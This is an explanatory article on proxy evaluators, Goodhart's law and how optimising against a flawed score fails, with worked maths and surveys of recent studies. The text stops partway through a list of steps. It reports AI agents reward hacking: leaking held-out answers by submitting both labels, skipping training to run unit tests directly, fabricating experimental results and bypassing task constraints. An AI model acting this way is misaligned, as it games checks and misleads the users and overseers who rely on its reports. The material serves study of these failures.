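# Proxy evaluators: choosing a stand-in when the intended evaluation is unavailable, and how optimising against it fails

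## What a proxy evaluator is and when an agent needs one

A proxy evaluator is anything an agent consults in place of the judgement that matters for its work. The agents discussed here are mostly AI systems built on language models, which write code, run experiments, make forecasts or draw up plans over many steps with little supervision. The judgement that matters often comes too late to guide such work, and sometimes never comes, so the agent relies on whatever is available, such as a test suite, a validation score, a simulator or another model's opinion. A proxy is worth using because it usually roughly matches the real judgement, but the two differ on some pieces of work, and an agent that optimises hard for a high score is good at finding those.

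*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten coding agents 73 tasks from the histories of real software projects, with tests the agents had to satisfy but could not run. Each task builds one feature in stages. In one example, the agent adds a command that starts a run, then a command that also waits for the run to finish, then support for file input. The agent gets a written specification for each stage, but the tests that decide success run outside its workspace after it finishes, and it is never told the result. So it writes its own tests, fixes the code until they pass, and stops. Nearly three quarters of all stages ended on a passing test of this kind, but only about half of those stages also passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. An agent that misreads the specification can write the same mistake into both the code and the test, so the test passes even though the code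 is wrong.

*Hidden tests* are tests that determine success and that the agent cannot see. A *self-test* is a test that an agent writes and runs on its own work.

### Target, proxy and candidates

Write $V$ for the *target evaluation*, the judgement that actually matters for a piece of work, whether or not anyone can obtain it in time. Write $U$ for the *proxy evaluator*, or *proxy* for short. Both assign a value to a candidate $x$, which might be a patch, a trained model, a probability or a plan. The candidates within the agent's reach form a set $X$. The *optimiser* is whatever process looks through $X$ for a high value of $U$: an agent that revises its code until a test passes, a program that samples a hundred answers and keeps the best one, a training run. In the ideal case it returns

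$$x_U = \arg\max_{x \in X} U(x),$$

although real optimisers see only a small part of $X$ and many of them stop at the first candidate that scores well enough. The user wanted the candidate with the highest $V$. The *selection gap* is the target value lost because the proxy, and not the target evaluation, chose the final candidate:

$$G = \max_{x \in X} V(x) - V(x_U).$$

Suppose an agent has three patches that meet 90%, 70% and 40% of what the users need, and its own tests score them at 80%, 95% and 50%. It submits the second patch because that one scored highest, so the selection gap is 20 percentage points (90% minus 70%).

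Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, makes the same distinction between a true quality that nobody can compute in practice and an evaluator that the system optimises instead, and measures the distance between them as the absolute difference of their scores on a single candidate. This distance differs from $G$ in a way that matters for selection. A model judge that marks every essay ten points too high still ranks them correctly, so its error doesn't change which essay is selected. But even a tiny average error can lead to the selection of a much worse essay if the error is concentrated on the one ranked first.

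*Optimisation pressure* is how hard candidates are searched, selected or trained for a high proxy score. One can count it in samples drawn, rounds of revision or training steps. As the next section explains, more pressure makes the winner more likely to be a candidate that the proxy overrates. When the proxy $U$ only accepts or rejects candidates, a *false pass* is a bad candidate that it accepts, and a *false fail* is a good candidate that it rejects. False fails can also cause harm, because an agent that trusts a wrong test may break correct code to satisfy it.

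What counts as $V$ depends on whose purpose the evaluation serves. The hidden tests are the target for the agents above, but they are another fallible proxy for the people who would use the software. Wang and colleagues discarded seven of the hundred tasks they had sampled, five of them because the tests of the complete feature required behaviour that no specification had mentioned.

### Why the target evaluation is out of reach

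Sometimes people withhold the intended evaluation on purpose. An examiner seals the exam paper because a student who has seen it can learn the answers without learning the subject, and a benchmark designer hides tests for the same reason. Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of delegation, which amount to four levels of access to $V$. From most access to least, the user tells the agent how to fix a failed stage, points out the behaviour that fails, reports only that the stage failed, or hands over the next specification and says nothing about the earlier work. In experiments, researchers withhold part of the data, called *held-out data*, from the search and use it only to check the result. According to Akhbari, AIRA₂, a system that evolves solutions to machine-learning tasks, splits each dataset into three parts. The agents train on one part, the search selects by scores on another,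 and neither uses the last part until the run ends.

Other evaluations are too slow. A forecast of next year's inflation can be checked against the actual figure, but not until next year. A harder case is an AI system that builds its own successor. Akhbari takes the successor's true quality to be how much better it is at producing its own successor, which shows only over a long horizon. Existing systems of this kind rely on something quicker, such as keeping the changes that raise a benchmark score.

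An agent may also need a proxy evaluator when the intended evaluation takes too much compute to run on every candidate. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better algorithms, can use on the order of 100 compute-hours to evaluate one solution, so it runs a quicker check first and drops the weak candidates. For those candidates, the quicker check replaces the full evaluation.

Some trials are too dangerous to run, whatever the budget. An agent that drafts an emergency shutdown procedure for a chemical plant cannot test it by causing an emergency. It has to rely instead on a simulation or the opinion of engineers who have read the draft.

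Sometimes the judgement does not exist yet. Tencent, the Chinese technology company where most of the *FeatureArc* team works, looked at 8,728 programming sessions between its users and a coding assistant. The user sent a follow-up in 43.5% of them. According to a model's annotations, the first follow-up added a constraint in 30.1% of those cases and clarified a requirement in 19.7%. Some of these users surely knew what they wanted and left it out, while others probably worked it out only after seeing the first attempt. The figures don't distinguish the two groups, but for the second group there was no $V$ to consult while the agent was working.

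These obstacles often occur together. A drug trial, for example, is slow, expensive and somewhat dangerous. It is still useful to identify which obstacles apply, because that determines how the proxy can be checked, if at all. If the intended evaluation is hidden or expensive, someone can consult it a few times to check the proxy. If it is slow, its result will eventually show how good the proxy was. If the user hasn't formed a judgement yet, neither check is possible, and the agent does better to ask the user a question.

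### Where the proxy comes from

A user can give an agent its proxy. In AlphaEvolve, the user supplies the evaluation code and the starting program, and the agent tries to raise the score that the code returns. Any flaw in the score then comes from the user, and the agent may have no way to recognise it.

An agent can also build its own proxy evaluator. Examples include the tests that coding agents write for their own code and a small simulation that an agent writes to try out a plan. These proxies are weak because they aren't independent of the work, since the agent that got the work wrong also wrote the check.

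An agent may also guess what the evaluator wants. If it knows someone will grade its report but has no rubric, it may imagine a grader and write for them. It might pad the report, for example, because it supposes that graders like length. Such a proxy exists only in the agent's reasoning, and may not be explicit even there, so nobody can inspect it as they would a test file. In practice, agents mix all these kinds of proxy. An agent might run the supplied tests, add a few of its own, and then tidy the code for an imagined reviewer.

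The kind of work largely settles which proxies are on offer.

| Kind of work | Target evaluation $V$ | Usual proxy $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tests (code) | Whether the software does what its users need | Self-tests, or a test suite that comes with the task |
| Experiments | Whether the method works on new data or at full scale | Validation score, small trial, surrogate model |
| Forecasts | What happens | Crowd forecast, or consistency with other forecasts |
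| Plans | The result of carrying the plan out | Simulator, simulated user, model judge |

In mathematics and some software, a proof checker can provide a stricter check than a test. It is a program that mechanically verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. A bad proof is very unlikely to pass, but someone still has to write the formal statement, and it has to be a *faithful formalisation*, one that has the same meaning as the informal claim or requirement. Suppose a function is required to sort a list, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies that statement, and the checker would accept a valid proof that it does.

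### Honest error, reward hacking and the kind of optimiser

A proxy can misjudge work that an agent did in good faith. For example, a patch can pass a test suite that has no case for empty files, even though the program crashes on them. This is honest proxy error. *Reward hacking*, by contrast, is getting a high proxy score by a method that does not serve the target. This definition depends on the method and not on intent, which is useful because intent is hard to establish in a language model.

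Akhbari lists several such routes from the Automated Alignment Researcher, a system in which nine parallel agents looked for ways to train a strong model from a weaker model's labels. Two of them do nothing to improve the training method. Some agents worked out the correct answer for a held-out example by submitting both possible labels and seeing which scored higher. Others ran the unit tests directly and skipped the training they were supposed to improve.

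Two other entries on the list are more borderline. In one, agents ran a method many times from different random starting points and shared only the best result. Researchers who report a lucky run do the same, sometimes without noticing. In the other, agents found regularities in the data, such as a most frequent answer to the maths problems, that raised the score. Held-out data doesn't expose this shortcut, because it contains the same regularities and the score rises there too.

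Akhbari cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark for research agents, which found fabricated or invalidated experimental results in 8 of 10 audited tasks. Akhbari also cites a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of 103 unprompted cases in which models bypassed or ignored a task's constraints. Together they show that reward hacking happens without anyone asking for it, but not how often, because ten tasks are too few to estimate a rate and the catalogue doesn't give the total number of runs. It is useful to distinguish reward hacking from honest error because the remedies differ. More test cases or repetitions reduce honest error, but an agent that can reach the answer key can still cheat until someone removes its access.

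The effect of a flawed proxy also depends on what the optimiser changes. Training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the proxy rewards a bad habit, the model can carry that habit into later tasks where the proxy is not used. Search at run time leaves the weights unchanged. The system generates candidates for the current task and keeps those that score well. In the simplest version, best-of-$N$, it draws $N$ candidates and returns the one with the highest score. A flaw in the proxy then spoils the current answer but need not affect later ones. Akhbari points out that the same agents with the same tools score higher under best-of-$N$ than in a single attempt, so a gain that looks like the result of better design may come only from more search.

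Some systems blur this distinction by rewriting the software that manages the model's tools and memory, and keeping the changes that raise a benchmark score. The model's weights don't change, but whatever the benchmark wrongly rewards persists into every later run.

### Goodhart's law and proxy failure

Goodhart's law comes from a paper on British monetary management that the economist Charles Goodhart wrote for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists that paper as the first reference to the law. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?* (2007), Goodhart recalled that the regularity was the demand for money, which was likely to become unstable once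 governments targeted it.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) proposes a single name, *proxy failure*, for a pattern that biologists and economists have encountered under many names. Its opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people also began to see live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the programme ended, they released the rats and the rat population surged.

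The account has a *regulator* with a goal (here $V$), a proxy (here $U$), and *agents* that the regulator rewards or selects by the proxy. In the paper's machine learning examples, the "agents" are the candidate strategies or outcomes, and the regulator is the AI system that chooses among them. Pressure towards failure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough that some causes raise the proxy without raising the goal, or raise the two unequally. For example, killing a rat and breeding one both bring in a tail, but breeding adds a rat instead of removing one. Once tails earn money, people shift towards the easiest way of getting them, which often does nothing for the goal.

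Optimising against a proxy can fail without anyone cheating. In the economic cases, people do respond knowingly. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, a statistician fits a prediction rule to clean data and publishes it, and the people it scores then alter the inputs that carry the most weight. But John and colleagues interpret drug addiction as the same kind of failure. Dopamine serves the brain as a rough signal of value, drugs raise the signal directly, and the brain comes to overvalue whatever led to the drug. This happens through competition between neural representations, which have no intentions. The same failure can occur when a search program keeps the highest-scoring of a thousand candidates, even if every candidate came from an honest attempt.

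On this account, a regulator cannot avoid using proxies, for three reasons. Many goals cannot be observed in a form that one can reward. Nobody can foresee every situation in which the proxy will have to serve. And choosing consistently between any two options requires a single ranking, which reduces a goal with many aspects to one number.

None of this makes failure certain. John and colleagues use the word "failure" for any divergence between proxy and goal, including mild ones that a regulator can tolerate, and they describe a pressure that other forces may counteract. Some signals in biology are tied so closely to the quality they indicate that an animal cannot fake them. A regulator that itself faces competition, such as a firm that will go out of business if its internal targets stop tracking its profits, has less room to let the proxy drift. John and colleagues also acknowledge that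 their claim that more complex systems are more prone to failure is a hypothesis that has not yet been rigorously tested. Optimising an imperfect proxy often does some good as well. For example, most code improves when it is made to pass decent tests. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent attempts to state formally when optimising a proxy serves a goal that nobody can measure and when it does harm.

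## Why optimising a flawed proxy can lower the real result

A search for a high proxy score returns the candidate with the highest $U$, and a high $U$ can come from real quality or from a large error in the proxy. The harm depends less on the average size of the errors than on which candidates they affect. A proxy that is safe in a short search can cause severe harm in a long one.

### Four mechanisms

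*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation breaks the relationship between a proxy and its target.

*Regressional* failure comes from whatever the proxy leaves out or gets wrong at random, so it affects every imperfect proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The team will get players who are better than average, but probably not the best ones, because speed and practice matter too.

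*Extremal* failure happens when a proxy tracks the real goal among ordinary candidates but stops doing so where the proxy is very high. The proxy may have been too simple from the start, like a straight line that fits the observed range of a curve but misses the bend outside it. The situation can also change, as when wind exceeds an anemometer's design limit and the instrument reads too low, which alters the link between measured wind speed and storm damage at the highest readings. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

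*Causal* failure happens when the optimiser's action on the world breaks the link between the proxy and the real goal. A teacher who alters the grade book raises grades without teaching students anything. Honest actions can also break the link. A model of wind speed may identify a good valley for windmills, but building many windmills there will slow the wind.

*Adversarial* failure requires another party with its own goals. Hanoi's rat breeders are the familiar example. In a less obvious version, the other party acts before the selection. Suppose a buyer picks products by a lab result, which is quality plus luck. A supplier who knows this sends only products that are both profitable and lucky in the lab. The buyer then picks the highest results and unknowingly selects for the supplier's profit.

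Regressional and extremal failure can arise from selection alone, while causal failure requires an intervention. An agent that samples twenty patches and submits the one that passes the most tests can end up with a patch that scored well because of noise or because it is an odd extreme case. If the agent can also edit the test file, it can directly break the link between test results and patch quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses "causal" differently, applying it to a case of pure selection. In that case, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a proxy learns to reward length, and selecting by that proxy yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would classify this as regressional or extremal failure.

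### When noise only inflates the score

Let $V$ and the error $E$ be independent standard normals, and let $U = V + E$. Half the variance of $U$ comes from each part, so the expected target value of a candidate with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}.$$

Suppose we draw 100 candidates and keep the one with the highest $U$. The largest of 100 standard normals averages about 2.51, and $U$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so the winner's $U$ averages about 3.55. Its expected $V$ is half of that, about 1.77.

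A random candidate is worth 0 on average, so the selection helped a lot, although the winner's score is twice its actual value. The best of the hundred by the target evaluation would have been worth about 2.51, so the selection gap is roughly 0.7. With 1,000 candidates, the gap grows to about 0.95, but the winner is also worth more, about 2.29.

Anyone who knows the two variances can correct the score by halving it. Halving doesn't change the order of the candidates, so the one with the highest $U$ is still the right choice. This kind of noise makes the winning score untrustworthy, but it isn't a reason to stop searching.

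### When more search makes the result worse

Take a proxy that is exactly right about every honest candidate: $U = V$, with $V$ a standard normal. Each candidate also has a 1% chance of being an exploit, with $U = 10$ and $V = 0$. Honest candidates practically never score 10, so a single exploit in the pool wins. If $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ standard normals, the expected target value of the winner is

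$$\mathbb{E}[V(x_U)] = 0.99^N \, m_N.$$

As the number of candidates $N$ increases, $m_N$ grows slowly, while $0.99^N$, the chance that the pool contains no exploit, shrinks towards zero. Their product peaks at about 1.53 with a little over 20 candidates, then falls.

| Candidates | Noisy proxy: winner's $U$ | Noisy proxy: winner's $V$ | Exploitable proxy: winner's $U$ | Exploitable proxy: winner's $V$ |
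|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.35 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.00 | almost 0 |

Over all candidates, the correlation between $U$ and $V$ is 0.71 in both examples. The exploitable proxy does better on a common test of quality: it puts two random candidates in the right order 99% of the time, against 75% for the noisy one. It also gives the better result at 10 candidates. The problem appears only in a longer search, and someone who watches only the proxy score will see it rise throughout.

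An error begins to matter when its frequency times the number of candidates approaches one. An exploit that turns up once in 10,000 attempts would do little damage in a search of 100 candidates, but would be selected in almost every search of 100,000. How much the proxy overrates the exploit matters much less. An exploit that scored 6 would do nearly as much harm as one that scored 10, since both would outscore almost every legitimate candidate.

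The same thing can happen in training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a case with three possible outputs, where the worst has a 2% probability and the highest proxy score. On the model's ordinary outputs, the proxy correlates positively with real acceptability. Training multiplies each output's probability by an exponential of its score, so the worst output becomes more likely as optimisation pressure increases.

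### Heavy-tailed error

Ordinary candidates can be exploits if the proxy's errors are occasionally enormous, because the candidates with enormous errors will get the top scores. This depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how fast errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x) \to \infty$ for every $t > 0$. The normal distribution has a light tail.

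Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write $U = V + X$, with $X$ the error, and ask what happens to $V$ among candidates whose score exceeds a threshold $t$. Suppose $X$ is independent of $V$ and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of $V$. Then, under a slightly stronger definition of a heavy tail,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

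In the limit, selecting for a high score does not improve quality at all, because a very high score almost always comes from one extreme error and carries no information about quality. If instead the tail of the error $X$ falls off faster than any exponential and the true value $V$ has no upper limit, the expected $V$ grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the target's, a higher proxy score $U$ goes with a lower $V$ among the top scores.

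Kwa and colleagues prove a related result for training. Developers who train a language model to score well on a *reward model*, a model fitted to human judgements, usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$, which measures how far the new distribution of outputs $P$ has moved from the old one $Q$. Under a heavy tail this penalty can fail. Shifting a probability of $c/t$ onto outputs that score above $t$ raises the average score by about $c$. As $t$ grows, the shift becomes so small that the KL divergence approaches zero. So some models behave almost exactly like the original and have arbitrarily high average scores, but are no more useful. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. They prove that such models exist, but not that training will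 find them, and they think the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-$N$ sampling avoids the severe version of this failure for a broad class of tails, including some heavy ones, because the winning score can grow no faster than a power of $\log N$. This limits how high the score can go but doesn't establish how much of it is error.

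Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, take up that question for best-of-$N$ when $V$ has an upper and a lower limit. Let $Q(u)$ be the average target value of candidates at score quantile $u$, so that $Q(0.99)$ describes candidates at the 99th percentile. The winner's expected value is then

$$V_N = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

The weight $Nu^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u = 1$ as $N$ grows. At 64 candidates, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. In the exploit example, $Q$ rises steadily and then drops to zero over the top 1%, so the failure has little effect at 10 candidates but dominates at 1,000.

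If the errors are independent, the outcome depends on the tail of their distribution. With normal errors, $V_N$ keeps improving towards the best possible value. With Laplace errors, whose tail is exactly exponential, it levels off above the value of a random candidate. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the value of a random candidate, and a higher correlation between proxy and target only postpones the decline. Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 candidates. When they drew errors from fairly heavy-tailed Student-$t$ distributions, with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, $V_N$ turned downward at all six correlations they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory predicts a fall in larger searches. A rising curve is therefore no evidence of what would happen in a larger search.

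Even normal errors become dangerous if they are larger for bad candidates than for good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the scores of correct and wrong answers as two normal distributions with means $\mu_c > \mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong ones vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

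$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

candidates. With a difference in means of 1, a difference in spread of 0.3 puts the crossover near 260 candidates, and a difference of 0.5 puts it near 7. A small misjudgement of the spread changes the safe amount of search enormously. In the setting of Gui and colleagues, errors that are largest for the worst candidates can push the result below random choice, which independent heavy tails cannot do in the limit.

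The evidence on whether real proxies have such heavy tails is fairly reassuring so far, but limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Several of their theorems also require errors to be independent of quality, which they concede is probably untrue of real errors. Gui and colleagues looked at public pools of 32 answers per question and found that tail failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. A pool of 32 is unlikely to contain an exploit that appears once in 1,000 attempts, but an agent running overnight can make far more than 32 attempts.

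They also found a failure that depended on the proxy's input. When a reward model scored answers to competition maths problems using both the question and the answer, the best search size was 64 candidates. With only the answer, the best size fell to 4, and at 256 candidates the share of correct answers was about 6 percentage points below the peak.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

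The models so far treat the proxy's error as random. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) starts instead from the features the proxy omits. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes their model and tests its main assumption.

A state of the world has $n$ features, each a real number with a lower bound. The target $V$ depends on all of them, but the proxy $U$ depends on only $k < n$, and the rest are called *unmentioned*. A cost function limits which states are feasible. All three functions are continuous and increase with every feature they depend on, so more of any feature raises both $V$ and the cost. The optimiser moves through feasible states towards the highest $U$.

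Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every unmentioned feature ends at its lower bound. Suppose some unmentioned feature is still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly frees resources and leaves $U$ unchanged. Spending those resources on a feature that the proxy counts then raises $U$, so the process had not reached the maximum.

To show that this end state is bad for $V$, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For any level of $V$, the set of states that reach that level within the cost limit must be closed and bounded, so moving far enough in any direction either lowers $V$ below that level or exceeds the cost limit. The condition ignores the lower bounds on features. They prove that it holds exactly when, for every proxy and every level of $V$, however low, the proxy omits some feature whose lower bound, if low enough, lets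 optimisation reduce $V$ to that level.

Neth objects that Compactness doesn't predict when the true value $V$ will fall. Let the features be happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, both at least 0, with $V = x + y$, a proxy $U = x$, and a cost limit $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best feasible state has $x = y \approx 3.32$ and $V \approx 6.64$. Optimising the proxy leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, so $V \approx 4.25$. This is a clear loss from a start at $(3, 3)$, where $V = 6$, but a small gain from $(2, 2)$, where $V = 4$. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one is a loss and the other a gain. The theorem covers only what would happen if the features' lower bounds were low enough, and here beauty cannot fall below zero.

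Compactness also rules out any target with a worst possible value. Neth finds this implausible, since proxies can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest $V$, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then misses the best outcome, so the selection gap is positive. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. The start at $(3, 3)$ meets this condition, unlike the start at $(2, 2)$.

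Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once the theorem puts the unmentioned feature at its minimum, the result is worse than the start by assumption. It is more useful to ask whether the condition holds for a given task. It can easily hold when an agent edits a working program, because the program already has security or readability that the tests ignore and that users would miss badly. An agent that starts from an empty file usually has much less to lose. Optimising the proxy can still produce a poor program, but that may be better than having no program at all.

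The model describes where unlimited optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there, and real agents stop long before that point. Of the remedies Neth considers, he finds that the practical ones need information about the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy during optimisation so that it always includes the features to which $V$ is currently most and least sensitive, but anyone who can measure those sensitivities has little need for a proxy. Stopping when $V$ starts to fall requires less information, but someone still has to notice the fall, which may show up late.

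### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that reward hacking is structurally unavoidable for any optimised agent under a finite evaluation, whatever the training method. Their argument adapts the economic result that employees with several duties neglect the ones their employer can't easily measure.

Quality has $N$ dimensions and the evaluation covers $K < N$ of them. The agent divides a limited budget of effort, with diminishing returns in each dimension. The user gives dimension $i$ the weight $w_i$. The agent acts as if its weight were

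$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i,\\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_i > 0$ is the reward for that dimension and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation, as opposed to the user's own goals, drives the agent. Uncovered dimensions always lose weight relative to covered ones. Wang and Huang conclude that the agent puts too little effort into them and that total quality falls short of the ideal.

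Showing that an agent falls short of the ideal is much weaker than showing that it makes things worse. In an example with two equally important dimensions, quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one. With a budget of 1, $\lambda = 0.5$ and all other weights equal to 1, the ideal split is half and half, for a total quality of 1.41. The agent puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension and gets 1.34, which is about 5% below the ideal but still far better than no work. Doubling its budget raises total quality to 1.90. In this model, a larger budget helps even under a flawed evaluation. The shortfall corresponds to what follows from Minimal Balance, but the proof does not establish the decline that follows from Actual Balance.

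Even the shortfall depends on an extra assumption. Wang and Huang intend their result to hold whether or not the first bit of effort in each dimension is infinitely productive. Without that condition, the strict version can fail. If the covered dimension is so productive that the ideal plan already puts all effort there, the agent will do the same and there will be no shortfall. Neglecting an uncovered dimension can lower the real result only if the ideal plan puts some effort there, which is essentially what Minimal Balance requires.

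Their treatment of single scores is weaker still, because one score can take account of every dimension. They reply to the objection that one evaluator could judge a whole piece of work by claiming that a single score covers only one dimension ($K = 1$), however complex the evaluator. But the user's own objective, $\sum_i w_i q_i$, where $q_i$ is the quality in dimension $i$, is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would reach the ideal. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, likewise argues that compression into a score doesn't prove that hacking must occur, because a score can preserve exactly the ordering that a task needs. Problems arise when the score misjudges something that the optimiser can reach.

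Wang and Huang also argue that agents with more tools do worse. Pairs of tools can interact, so the dimensions of quality grow with the square of the number of tools, while the evaluation budget usually grows more slowly, and the share of dimensions covered tends to zero. This is plausible as a warning about test coverage, but the number of dimensions doesn't measure how much they matter, and a thousand uncovered interactions may hardly matter. Wang and Huang propose a good test, giving the same model more tools and measuring quality on the dimensions that nobody evaluates, but they report no such experiment.

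An agent that responds to an evaluation will tend to neglect anything worth effort that the evaluation omits. Neglect is milder than reward hacking, in which the agent scores well by a route that doesn't serve the target. A programmer who writes no documentation because nobody checks it has neglected part of the job, but the code may still pass its tests because it works.

### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

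Gao and colleagues made the standard measurements of how optimising a proxy first raises the target and then lowers it. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against those proxies, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

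They measured optimisation pressure as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_0)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the optimised one. The gold score, counted from its starting value, fitted a different formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the weights, and each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures the early gain and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and the RL curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model.

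The distance $d$ grows very slowly with $n$ in best-of-$n$ sampling, whereas training has no comparable limit. The divergence of best-of-$n$ is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$, its square root, is at most about 1.9 for 100 candidates and 2.9 for 10,000.

These curves were fitted to results from one experimental set-up, in which a model stood in for the human. Wahi cites later work in which Khalaf and colleagues found that, with selection at run time, the target can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might break down for models that could actively manipulate a proxy, which their own models were too weak to do. That warning seems to apply now, since the research agents worked out held-out answers by submitting both labels.

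### Weights, selection and prompts

An agent system can also raise its score by rewriting its *persistent prompt*, the instructions, examples or notes that it carries from one task to the next. Wahi compares this with training and with selection among outputs. The failure is the same in all three, and it can happen even if the system doesn't understand the judge's weakness. If a judge overvalues length, for example, training can make the model wordier, selection can keep the wordiest samples, and a revised prompt can ask for more elaboration.

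The methods differ in which behaviours they can produce and in how easily their changes can be inspected and undone. Selection can return only what the model already produces, so it finds a rare exploit only if it draws enough samples. Training can make a model regularly do what it would almost never have done before, and the changed weights are hard to inspect. A prompt is easy to read and undo, but one new line can alter the answers to every later task. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt included vocabulary that a model judge preferred. The judge's pass rate for the system's reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

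To show how the location of an error matters, Wahi calculates exact results for an imaginary model with five possible outputs and an average target value of 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor outputs, while Proxy B overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Wahi represents training as free redistribution of probability among the outputs, and a short prompt as a limited tilt of the probabilities along one fixed direction. Best-of-$n$ draws up to 4,096 samples.

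| Optimiser | Proxy A: highest $V$ on the way | Proxy A: final $V$ | Proxy B: final $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free redistribution | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-$n$ | 0.68 | 0.10 | almost 0 |
| Limited tilt | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, best-of-$n$ peaks at 8 samples and ends far below its starting value. The limited tilt avoids this drop because it can't concentrate on the rarest output. Under proxy B the limit gives no protection, because the overrated output is already common and a small shift is enough to reach it. Wahi's outputs are invented, so the numbers can't show how often either pattern occurs in practice, but they do show that the three methods have no fixed ranking by safety.

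Distance from the original model is an imperfect guide to danger. If the proxy's errors all lie within an interval of width $M$, a system at divergence $D$ from the original can overrate its own work by at most $M\sqrt{D/2}$ more than the original did. This bound applies to all three methods, but it already allows an increase of 0.84 $M$ for best-of-10, so it constrains little. A cap on the number of prompt edits provides even less protection, because a short edit can change behaviour a great deal.

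Many systems combine these methods, which compounds the errors. In the earlier example, suppose a prompt revision raises the share of exploits from 1% to 5%. With 10 samples per task, the expected value of the winner drops from 1.39 to 0.92, the same drop as going from 10 samples to 100 with exploits still at 1%. If the developer then trains the model on the winning outputs, the model learns the exploit and may keep using it after someone corrects the prompt.

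## How to choose a proxy and check it before relying on it

An agent or developer who has to rely on a proxy can reduce these risks by taking the following steps:

1. State the target evaluation and why it is unavailable. For an agent that has to speed up a shop's website, the target might be how long customers wait for a page next month, which nobody can measure yet.
2. List the available proxies, including a quicker version of the target itself, such as waiting times in the first hour after release.
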